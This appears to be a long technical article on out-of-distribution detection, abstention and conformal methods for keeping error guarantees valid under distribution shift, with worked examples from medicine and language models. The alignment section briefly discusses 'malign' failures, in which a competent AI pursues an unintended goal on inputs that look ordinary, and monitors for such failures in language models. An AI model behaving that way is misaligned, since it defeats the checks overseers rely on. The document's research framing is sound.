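# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as a way to keep statistical guarantees valid

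## Statistical guarantees and the inputs they cover

A statistical guarantee for a learned system is a proved limit on how often the system errs. Someone tests the system on a sample of inputs and counts the mistakes, and a theorem converts the count into a bound on the error rate for new inputs. The theorem applies only if the new inputs come from the same source as the sample. In practice they often don't, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner, a disease becomes more common, or a user uploads a photograph of something the system has no label for.

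Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, as they arrive, inputs unlike those a system was tested on. Abstention means giving no answer to an input, or taking no ordinary action on it. One proposal combines the two by having the system abstain on any input that a detector flags as out-of-distribution. The remaining inputs should then resemble the tested ones closely enough for the original guarantee to hold.

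The reference distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs that the training or calibration data came from and for which the guarantee was proved. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than P.

### Bounds on the error rate

Many guarantees follow a pattern that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Under a PAC-style bound, the error rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe ε as the margin of error one is willing to allow and δ as the risk that the sample happened to be unrepresentative.

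*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives the simplest such bound, which applies to a finished classifier and a fresh test set. If the classifier's true error rate is ε, the chance that it gets m independent test examples all right is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this upper bound equal to δ gives $\varepsilon = \ln(1/\delta)/m$. So a classifier that makes no mistakes in 300 tests has, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most about 1%, since ln 20 is roughly 3. The same idea works when the classifier makes some mistakes, though the arithmetic is messier. In Langford's example, a forecaster who always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100, so with 90% confidence the true error rate lies between 30% and 47%.

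This argument relies on the assumption about inputs twice. Multiplying the probabilities requires every test example to be drawn independently from the same distribution. The error rate is also defined as the probability of a mistake on a draw from P, so a bound on it doesn't apply to draws from Q. Suppose all 300 test photographs show daytime scenes, but a fifth of the photographs in use show night scenes, on which the classifier always fails. The error rate in use is then at least 20%. The 1% bound is still correct, but only for daytime photographs. Langford calls independent sampling from the distribution the model's "only unverifiable assumption" and concedes that even the weather example satisfies it imperfectly, because neighbouring days resemble each other. Software engineers who test programs on random inputs rely on the same assumption. Walkinshaw and colleagues note that these engineers'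 conclusions about reliability presuppose an accurate "operational profile", meaning that the tester sampled from the distribution of inputs the program will receive in use.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability chosen in advance, called the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard method, which works with any trained model.

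This example uses a classifier of animal photographs, a target coverage of 80%, and nine labelled photographs that were not used in training. A real application would use several hundred or more.

1. For each of the nine, compute a score: one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score marks a bad prediction. Say the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.85.
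2. Pick the cut-off. With n calibration examples and target coverage 1 − α it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.62.
3. For a new photograph, keep every label whose score is at most 0.62. If the classifier gives "fox squirrel" 0.55, "grey squirrel" 0.40 and "marmot" 0.05, their scores are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, and the prediction set contains the two squirrels.

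The guarantee follows from ranking the new photograph's score for its true label, which is still unknown, together with the nine calibration scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration photographs, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of falling at or below the eighth calibration score, in which case the prediction set contains the true label.

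The phrase "equally likely to take any place" relies on an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint probability the same. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite collection are also exchangeable, though they are not independent, so the condition is somewhat weaker than the one behind the PAC-style bound. It still rules out a new input from a different source.

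The proof makes assumptions about the data but not the model, so a poor classifier produces larger, less useful sets without invalidating the guarantee. The guarantee is an average over both calibration samples and inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, the coverage for any particular sample typically lands between 88% and 92%. Because the guarantee also averages over inputs, high coverage on common cases can hide low coverage on rare ones.

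### How new inputs can differ

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the correct label for each input stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model for diagnosing disease from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where only 5% of patients are infants. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* gives a cleaner example. Researchers trained a system on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 biopsy slides, each digitised by two different scanners, so the tissue was identical and only the scanner changed. Covariate shift is in one respect the most tractable kind of shift, because anyone who knows the density ratio (how many times more probable an input is under Q than under P) can recover the coverage by weighting the calibration scores by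 it.

In label shift, the labels change in frequency, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. For example, a disease may be more common in one region than another. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), uses the term differently, to mean the arrival of new classes.

An input belongs to a new class when its true label is not on the system's list. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a dataset built to isolate this case, defines it formally as training data and new data having no labels in common. A conformal set never contains the true label of such an input, because it can only contain labels on that list. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how researchers sort new classes into near and far, according to how close they are in meaning to the known ones. For a classifier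 of food photographs, a dish missing from the training data is near and a selfie is far.

Researchers don't all agree on which of these a detector should flag. Many want it to catch only new classes. In the "full-spectrum" setting of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, the ideal system accepts a familiar class in an unfamiliar style and classifies it correctly. That aim is sensible for classification, but it makes a guarantee harder to keep, since a change of style can also break coverage.

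The last category is deliberately crafted inputs, such as an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier err. Yang and colleagues count these as covariate shift, which is formally right as long as the correct label stays the same. But an attacker can study the system first and choose inputs based on what they learn, so there may be no stable distribution Q to estimate.

### Coverage after a shift in medical images

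In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested what happens to coverage when the assumption fails. They trained five neural networks on image patches from three of the five clinics in CAMELYON17, a collection of 50 digitised tissue slides with the tumour regions marked. The networks correctly classified 97.56% of held-out patches from those three clinics. For each network, the researchers then built conformal sets using ten different calibration samples of 1,000 images each.

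Coverage matched the target on test images from the clinics the networks had trained on, but not on images from the other two clinics. It also missed the target when the researchers resampled the test images from the training clinics to change how often each class occurred. A second dataset, of skin lesions in seven categories, shows why. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. Overall coverage therefore has to fall if melanomas become more frequent.

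The paper shows these failures as curves and gives no figures for the drop. Other medical work suggests that the drop can be very large. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict kidney disease, the coverage target was 90%. Coverage was 97% on the original validation data but between 22% and 25% on another patient population. One model still returned a single label for every patient in the new population, so its output looked as precise as before, but about three quarters of those labels were wrong. Failures can also be more common in some groups of patients than in others. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports coverage near the target on internal data but too low on two outside sets of retinal images. In one of those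 sets, the failures were concentrated among patients with severe disease.

Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage by recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics. This requires labelled data from every new place of use, which they admit might be a very large burden, and someone first has to notice that recalibration is due. The kidney study recommends monitoring coverage as an alarm. Unlike a detector, which needs only the input, this requires the true labels, which arrive after the system has made its predictions, if they arrive at all.

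### Detectors and what follows a flag

A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of reference inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it lets through. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30% flags 495 ordinary inputs and 70 OOD ones. About seven in eight flags are then false alarms, and 30 OOD inputs still reach the system. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

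The false alarm rate is easier to know than the miss rate. Reference data are enough to control false alarms, and Angelopoulos and Bates do so by setting the threshold with the same ranking argument that gives prediction sets their coverage. The miss rate depends on which inputs turn up in use, so it can't be determined from the reference data without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe an early scheme that combines a detector with prediction sets. It flags at most 5% of inputs and gives 90% coverage on the rest, where both figures are for inputs from P.

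Because the threshold is adjustable, researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts hospital deaths, *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. For a detector, it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random reference input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because a system in use runs at a single threshold, benchmarks also report error at a fixed operating point. When familiar inputs are counted as the positives, as Yang and colleagues do, a common choice amounts to the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

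When the detector flags an input, the system abstains and switches to a fallback, which may be a human decision, a simpler controller or a full stop. Yang and colleagues' standard example is a self-driving car that meets something absent from its training data, issues a warning and hands control to the driver.

### Why AI alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including when the systems become very capable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that such systems need assurance that they will never fail too badly, whether on new distributions or in rare cases. In his view, an average-case guarantee on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails badly may quickly cause irreversible damage.

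The PAC-style bound supports the worry about rare cases. Three hundred flawless tests still allow an error rate of one in a hundred. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million flawless tests, and even then a system that makes a million decisions a day could fail daily. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could help with failures on new distributions, but not with these mistakes, which occur on inputs from P.

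Christiano also distinguishes benign failures, in which the system handles a novel situation incompetently, from malign ones, in which it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and hopes instead for worst-case guarantees against malign ones. Out-of-distribution detectors are more naturally suited to benign failures, because the novelty of the input causes those failures. A malign failure might begin with an input that looks ordinary by any novelty score.

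His candidate methods were adversarial training (searching for inputs that cause failures and training on them), formal verification, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. An earlier version of the list included implicit ensembles such as Bayesian neural networks, which researchers often use to measure a model's uncertainty, but he removed them because he had grown too pessimistic about them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research also started from the premise that a single failure could be catastrophic in high-stakes use. They used adversarial training to build a classifier that filters out text in which someone gets injured, with people and software tools searching for cases it missed. Detection with a fallback is a less ambitious plan, which accepts that the system will be wrong on some unfamiliar inputs and tries to keep it from acting on them.

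## How flagging unfamiliar inputs could preserve a guarantee

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two ways to cope with a change in distribution. One is to detect the change and use a fallback, and the other is to make statistical assumptions strong enough for the system to generalise correctly.

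For detection to preserve a statistical guarantee, four premises have to hold:

1. The system's error rate is bounded on the inputs from P that the detector accepts, meaning those it doesn't flag.
2. The detector flags the inputs on which that bound fails.
3. The detector seldom flags ordinary inputs.
4. The fallback is safe.

If all four conditions hold, the system rarely gives a wrong answer, does no harm when it abstains, and still answers most inputs.

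### What the premises require

The bound on accepted inputs from P is the easiest to get. Errors on accepted inputs are a subset of all errors, so adding a detector barely changes the original bound. If the system errs on at most 0.1% of inputs from P and the detector flags 1% of them, the error rate among the rest is at most 0.1%/0.99, or 0.101%. The system can also abstain on familiar inputs when its confidence is low. Dietterich's *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* explains how to set a confidence threshold on calibration data and obtain a PAC-style bound on errors among predictions above it. Theorems on this kind of abstention are the main evidence for premise 1.

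Premise 2 is much more demanding because it concerns inputs on which the system is unreliable, and novelty is only a proxy for unreliability. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise brightness. It would misclassify an American tank in sunshine, even though the training data contained many American tanks and many sunny scenes. The detector would have to pick up that the combination was new and that the training data didn't determine the correct label. The evidence on whether detectors can do this comes from benchmarks, from theorems about what a detector can learn, and from attempts to craft inputs that evade detection.

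One framework, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), has a proven guarantee close to premises 2 and 3 combined. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible given the data, and answers only when all of them agree. For the American tank in sunshine, the hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" give different answers, so the learner abstains and asks a human for the label. Under certain conditions it asks only a limited number of times and makes no critical errors, even when the inputs don't come from a fixed distribution. But the correct hypothesis has to be in the set from the start, and Taylor and colleagues report that efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as low-dimensional linear ones. They want guarantees this strong because a single error could be very harmful, and they consider conformal prediction at 95% insufficient for the same reason.

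Premise 3 makes the system useful, since a detector that flagged everything would satisfy premise 2. A threshold set on reference data controls false alarms only while ordinary inputs still come from P. In one test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations flagged 98.4% of harmless ones translated into Swahili.

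michaelcohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describes an agent, designed with Marcus Hutter, that shows how premises 3 and 4 can pull against each other. The agent has no separate detector. It considers several models of the world that fit its past observations, judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts, and defers to a human mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. In a new situation at least one model tends to predict something bad, so the agent defers. michaelcohen proves that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the first to cause an event of a given complexity. If the event happens, the mentor caused it. The result therefore protects people only as far as the mentor is careful. It also requires the true environment to be among the agent's models, and an agent pessimistic enough to be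 safe might always defer, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah points out in a comment on the post. For more practical systems, the evidence on premise 4 comes from how well people and backup controllers perform after a handover.

### An error budget

Real detectors miss some novel inputs, so premise 2 holds only partly. To see what this costs, suppose that a fraction a of the inputs in use are novel and the rest come from P. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, a paper on abstaining from both difficult and unfamiliar inputs, model deployment as a mixture of this kind. A wrong answer then has two possible sources. The system can accept an input from P and get it wrong, or the detector can miss a novel input that the system then gets wrong. Adding the two gives

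$$\text{rate of accepted errors} = (1-a)\,\mathrm{err}_P + a\,m\,e$$

Here err_P is the share of inputs from P that the system accepts and gets wrong, m is the detector's miss rate, and e is the error rate on the novel inputs it misses.

In this example, err_P is 0.1%, e is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The miss rate is 55%, about what Feng and colleagues measured for their best monitors of language models at that false-alarm rate.

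| | One novel input in 1,000 | One novel input in five |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no detector | 0.15% | 10.1% |
| Accepted errors with the detector | 0.13% | 5.6% |
| Share of inputs flagged | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of flags that are true | 4% | 92% |

When novel inputs are rare, the error rate stays close to the 0.1% guarantee, but mostly because there is little to detect, and about 24 out of 25 flags are false alarms. When novel inputs are common, nearly all flags are correct and the detector prevents almost half of the errors, yet the error rate is still 5.6%, more than fifty times the guarantee. Improving the system's accuracy on P would hardly help, since missed novel inputs account for 5.5 of those 5.6 percentage points. To keep the error rate below 0.2%, the detector could miss only about 1.2% of novel inputs.

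Whoever deploys the system can measure err_P and the false-alarm rate in advance, but not a, m or e. Franc and colleagues note that a is unknown and often changes over time, and they chose their objective partly to avoid depending on it. An adversary who finds one input that the system accepts and gets wrong can send it repeatedly, making a, m and e all equal to one. The formula therefore shows what a deployment would need, but it becomes a guarantee only if someone can bound the product a·m·e.

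It also assumes that the fallback never errs. If the fallback gets 5% of flagged inputs wrong and one input in 1,000 is novel, the total error rate rises by about 0.05 percentage points to 0.18%, which is worse than having no detector. Most flagged inputs here are ordinary ones that the system would have handled correctly, so the detector reduces errors only if the fallback is wrong on fewer than about 2% of flagged inputs. With one novel input in five, the same fallback adds about half a percentage point, and the detector is still clearly worth having.

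### Bounding the density ratio

There is another route to a guarantee, which doesn't require estimates of m or e. Suppose every accepted input is at most L times as probable under Q as under P. Let c(x) be the probability that the system errs on input x. Under covariate shift, c(x) is the same for both distributions. Then

$$\sum_{x\ \text{accepted}} Q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\; L\sum_{x\ \text{accepted}} P(x)\,c(x)\;=\;L\cdot \mathrm{err}_P$$

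With err_P = 0.1% and L = 10, the system gives wrong answers on at most 1% of inputs from Q, whichever inputs it gets wrong. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) give a simple case where P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform on the lower half. No input is more than twice as probable under Q, so the error rate at most doubles and it may be better not to abstain at all. At the other extreme, an input that never occurs under P has an infinite ratio, and the detector must flag it.

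So a detector that flagged every input with a ratio above L would meet premise 2, with L·err_P as the bound. But the ratio depends on Q, and a detector built only from reference data can at best estimate how probable an input is under P, which does not determine the ratio. An unusual but legitimate medical scan, for example, might be equally rare under P and Q, so its ratio would be 1. An input that makes up 1% of P and half of Q has a ratio of 50 even though it is familiar.

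*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally probable under the familiar curve, so a detector that scores inputs by that curve gives them the same score. But 2 is about 7 times more probable under the novel curve than under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. If the novel inputs were centred on −2 instead, these figures would swap, and the familiar data would not reveal the change. Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs therefore does not help in choosing which side to flag. Li and colleagues also point out that a density depends on the units or coordinates of the input, whereas the ratio of two densities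 does not.

The same ratio appears when researchers derive the best rule for abstaining. Franc and colleagues score each input by the probability that the classifier errs on it, plus a constant times the ratio of its density among novel inputs to its density under P. The best rule rejects inputs whose score is too high. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a score that contains the inverse of this ratio. Franc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm given only data from P can reliably approach the best rule for every possible pair of distributions. Their own method also uses an unlabelled sample of the inputs the system receives in use.

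### Taylor's conservative classifiers

Jessica Taylor, first author of the MIRI survey, worked out what the best rule would be if both distributions were known. Her motivating example is a system that learns to make moral judgements from ordinary problems and then has to judge whether to cover the universe with tiny smiley faces. Nothing in its training guarantees that it will judge this correctly, so it should be able to decline and ask a human.

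She writes p_train for the distribution of training inputs (P in the earlier notation) and p_test for the system's own prediction of the next input (its estimate of Q). Using the classifier on input x incurs an unknown loss c(x), which is known only to average at most 1 over the training distribution. Abstaining always incurs a loss of k. The system chooses π(x), the probability of using the classifier on x, to minimise its expected loss under the worst possible c.

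The derivation starts by capping the expected cost of using the classifier at some number d. The worst cost function concentrates all its cost on the one input that is most over-represented among accepted test inputs relative to training. The cap therefore holds for every cost function exactly when p_test(x)·π(x) is at most d·p_train(x) for each x. Abstaining as seldom as this allows gives the acceptance rule

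$$\pi(x)=\min\!\left(1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right)$$

Inputs with a density ratio of at most d always go to the classifier. Above that, the chance of using the classifier falls in proportion as the ratio rises. The worst-case total cost is then

$$k\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\;1-d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right)\right]+d$$

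The first term is the penalty for abstaining, and the second is the upper bound on errors. The last step is to choose the d that minimizes their sum.

For example, suppose there are only two questions, one everyday and one strange. The everyday question makes up 99% of training and 80% of predicted use, and abstaining has a loss of 10. Always using the classifier could give an average loss of 20, because the strange question could have a loss of 100 and still add only 1 to the training average. Always abstaining gives a loss of 10. With the best d, about 0.81, the system always answers the everyday question and answers the strange one 4% of the time, for a worst-case average loss of about 2.7.

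That remaining 4% shows a weakness of the rule. Unless an input has zero probability in training, the system sometimes uses the classifier on it. Taylor found this somewhat worrying and suspected that a principled fix would give a better system. A low average loss isn't very reassuring if one wrong answer to the strange question would be a disaster.

The rule requires p_train and an accurate prediction of the inputs the system will meet. A detector built from reference data lacks that prediction. The result also depends on how one describes the inputs. If each input includes a timestamp, every new input is later than anything in training, so the system will almost always abstain.

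For a series of inputs, Taylor replaces p_test(x) with the expected number of appearances of x. This makes the system more cautious about inputs that are likely to recur. The extension assumes that losses add up across inputs and that the system's decisions don't influence which inputs come later. Neither assumption is safe in general. In her related work on quantilizers, AI systems that pick at random from the best fraction of possible actions, Taylor describes a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. A computer elsewhere records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades runs the record as a program. If that record happens to be the code of a dangerous AI, the harm comes entirely from the sequence. No single trade is more than twice as probable as it would be under a coin toss, so checking each decision separately would not reveal the problem.

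The classifier's ratio bound also applies to quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that choosing at random from the top 10% of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of choosing from the whole distribution. The ratio is known by construction because the designer supplies the base distribution and the system controls its own choices, whereas a classifier in use does not control the inputs it receives.

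Kalai and Kanade later obtained a bound of the same form as Taylor's without assuming that either distribution is known. Their algorithm instead uses labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from Q. The bound adds the penalty for abstaining times the amount by which Q exceeds a multiple of P to that same multiple times an error bound on P, with the multiple chosen to minimize the sum. The related framework of PQ learning uses the same kinds of data, but limits errors on Q and abstentions on P separately.

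## Abstaining on doubtful inputs with a guaranteed error rate

To meet premise 1, a system can abstain on familiar inputs that it would probably get wrong. Researchers have studied this kind of abstention since the 1950s. As long as the inputs come from P, researchers can bound the error rate on the inputs the system answers for almost any classifier, though the system may have to abstain often.

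### Chow's rule and selective risk

In 1957, C. K. Chow studied when a machine that recognises characters should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. If the most probable label has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the machine should answer when 1 − p is at most c and abstain otherwise. For example, suppose a machine gives the letter O a probability of 70% and the digit zero 30%, and the penalty for sending the character to a clerk is 0.2. The expected penalty for answering is 0.3, so the machine should send the character to the clerk. In 1970, Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions that this rule produces.

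Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but a trained network's often aren't. It also requires someone to set a penalty for abstaining, which is hard in cases such as a car's autopilot disengaging itself, an example from Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They prefer to cap the error rate among the answers and then answer as many inputs as possible. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) had introduced the term "selective classification" and studied how much accuracy a classifier gains by answering less. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) noted that nobody had yet formally derived the best strategy under a cap on the error rate, even for a known distribution. That strategy has the same form as Chow's rule, a threshold on the probability of error.

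The quantity under the cap is the selective risk. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}_P[\,g(x)\,]}$$

Selective risk is err_P from the error budget, the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, divided by the answered share. Most papers call the answered share "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. If a system answers 200 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong, its err_P is only 4%, but its selective risk is 20%, which is the error rate that matters to someone who relies on the answers.

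Conformal prediction sets guarantee coverage only on average over all inputs, so they don't bound the selective risk either. Suppose the sets for 1,000 inputs have 90% coverage, and the system answers only when its set contains a single label, which happens 300 times. All 100 sets that miss the true label could be among those 300, and then a third of the answers would be wrong. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) also warn in *Conformal Alignment* that the coverage guarantee does not extend to a selected subset.

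### The SGR algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), finds a confidence threshold for a trained classifier. It needs a confidence score and m labelled examples from P that were not used in training. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the network's highest output probability as the score. The user chooses a target selective risk and a permitted probability δ that the guarantee fails.

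1. Sort the m examples by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as the first threshold, and count the classifier's mistakes on the examples at or above it.
3. Turn the count into an upper bound on the true error rate. If there are k mistakes on n accepted examples, the bound is the value of b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta'$$

4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold so as to answer more inputs. If not, try a higher one. Each step halves the range that remains, so with 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps.
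5. Divide the permitted failure probability among the steps, so that δ′ = δ/13.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing k or fewer mistakes in n tests when the true error rate is b. When k = 0, it reduces to $(1-b)^n$, from which Langford derived the simplest bound. Solving the equation exactly gives a tighter bound than the usual approximations.

Step 5 uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. This raises the bound on the error rate only a little. For 3,900 flawless tests and δ = 0.001, spreading δ over 13 steps raises it from about 0.18% to 0.24%.

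The guarantee doesn't require a good confidence score. But if the score is poor, mistakes occur at all levels of confidence, so SGR has to set a high threshold and the system answers fewer inputs.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the selective risk. If the most confident answers include a cluster of mistakes, raising the threshold can leave mostly those mistakes. The binary search may then end at a threshold that misses the target, although SGR still reports a bound for that threshold, so the user can see the failure. A subtler problem is that the labels influence which thresholds the search visits, while Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed in advance.

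*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a simpler search that avoids both problems. It starts at the strictest threshold on a fixed grid, moves down one step at a time, and stops at the first threshold that fails the test. The search can certify an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes the test by mistake. The chance of that is at most δ, so the search doesn't need to divide δ among the steps.

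Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, they set a target error rate of 1%. The system answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they set a target of 2%. The system answered 59% of the images when an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's first five guesses, and 26% when only the first guess counted. The networks date from the mid-2010s, so the percentages answered are mainly of historical interest.

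The published bounds also look too tight for the stated confidence. The calibration figures for CIFAR-10 amount to about 31 mistakes on 3,900 accepted images, for which the equation in step 3 gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. For the ImageNet result, it gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. The error rates on fresh images stayed below the targets, but a guarantee at 99.9% confidence would have required the system to answer somewhat fewer of them.

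### The minimum abstention rate

How much a system must abstain depends first on how often it errs without abstaining. Kotte gives a simple lower limit. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, α the target, and p the answered share. The answers may contain errors on at most αp of all inputs. The remaining errors must fall on inputs where the system abstains, which make up 1 − p of the total. So μ is at most αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

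$$\text{share of abstentions}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If a model errs on 24% of inputs and the target is 10% error on the inputs it answers, it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. Kotte measured the 24% error rate for a 72-billion-parameter language model marking names in text. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42%, which raises the minimum to 35.6%. Kotte gives partial credit on this task, but the calculation only requires each input's error score to be at most 1. More calibration data or a tighter bound cannot lower these minimums.

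A system reaches the minimum abstention rate only if it abstains exclusively on inputs it would have got completely wrong. Real confidence scores are much worse at picking out these inputs. The CIFAR-10 network had a base error of about 6.5%, so a 1% target required abstaining on at least 5.5% of images, but SGR abstained on 21%. Some of the difference comes from requiring statistical confidence, and much of the rest comes from the confidence score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies the gap between a model's actual trade-off between error and abstention and the trade-off it would have if its confidence ranked the inputs perfectly.

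The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. When Geifman and El-Yaniv's system answered 60% of ImageNet images, about 10% of its first guesses were wrong. With another score they tried, based on how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off, the error rate was above 20% at the same share of images answered.

A threshold needs a confidence score that ranks inputs well, but the scores needn't be accurate probabilities. In Kotte's experiments they were often far off. The language models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on extracting structured data to 80% on a set of factual questions. On those questions, a target error rate of 10% among answered questions would require abstaining at least 78% of the time. Users can calculate this minimum before attempting any calibration by measuring the base error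 rate on a labelled sample.

### Conformal methods for language models

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of its exact words is a poor measure of confidence, especially for long answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead sample ten more answers to the same question and ask the model how many of them agree with the first. The system answers if the agreement score reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains.

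To choose λ, they use n questions with known answers. They pick the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{E(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where E(λ) is the number of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly at threshold λ. With 99 questions and a target of 10%, it may answer at most nine of them wrongly. If the next question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that the system answers it wrongly is then at most 10%. The proof requires that raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers. That is always true for a count over all questions, but not for the selective risk.

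The guarantee covers err_P, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. A system that answers half of all questions could meet a 10% target while a fifth of its answers were wrong. The difference between err_P and the selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, was small in one experiment, where a Gemini Pro model answered puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere. With a target of 10% and 3,200 calibration examples, the model abstained on 11.7% of the puzzles and answered 8.2% of them wrongly, a selective risk of about 9.3%. A threshold on the answer's log-probability, tuned to a similar error rate, made it abstain nearly twice as often. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

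The guarantee also depends on accurate grading. A language model graded the puzzle answers, and the researchers checked its grading by hand on 100 examples. They concluded that the graded error rate could be as much as five percentage points below the true rate, so a guarantee of 10% on graded errors could allow a true error rate of 15%.

Conformal Alignment, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, selects trustworthy outputs from a batch. "Alignment" here only means that an output meets some chosen criterion. In their main example, a model writes reports on chest X-rays, and a report meets the criterion if it is similar enough to one by a human expert. The method first trains a predictor of quality on some reports with known quality, and keeps others for calibration. Each new report gets a conformal p-value:

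$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration reports that score at least as high}}{1+\text{number of calibration reports}}$$

If three of the 199 calibration reports are bad and score at least as high as the new report, the new report's p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. A small p-value is evidence that the report is good, because bad reports rarely score so well.

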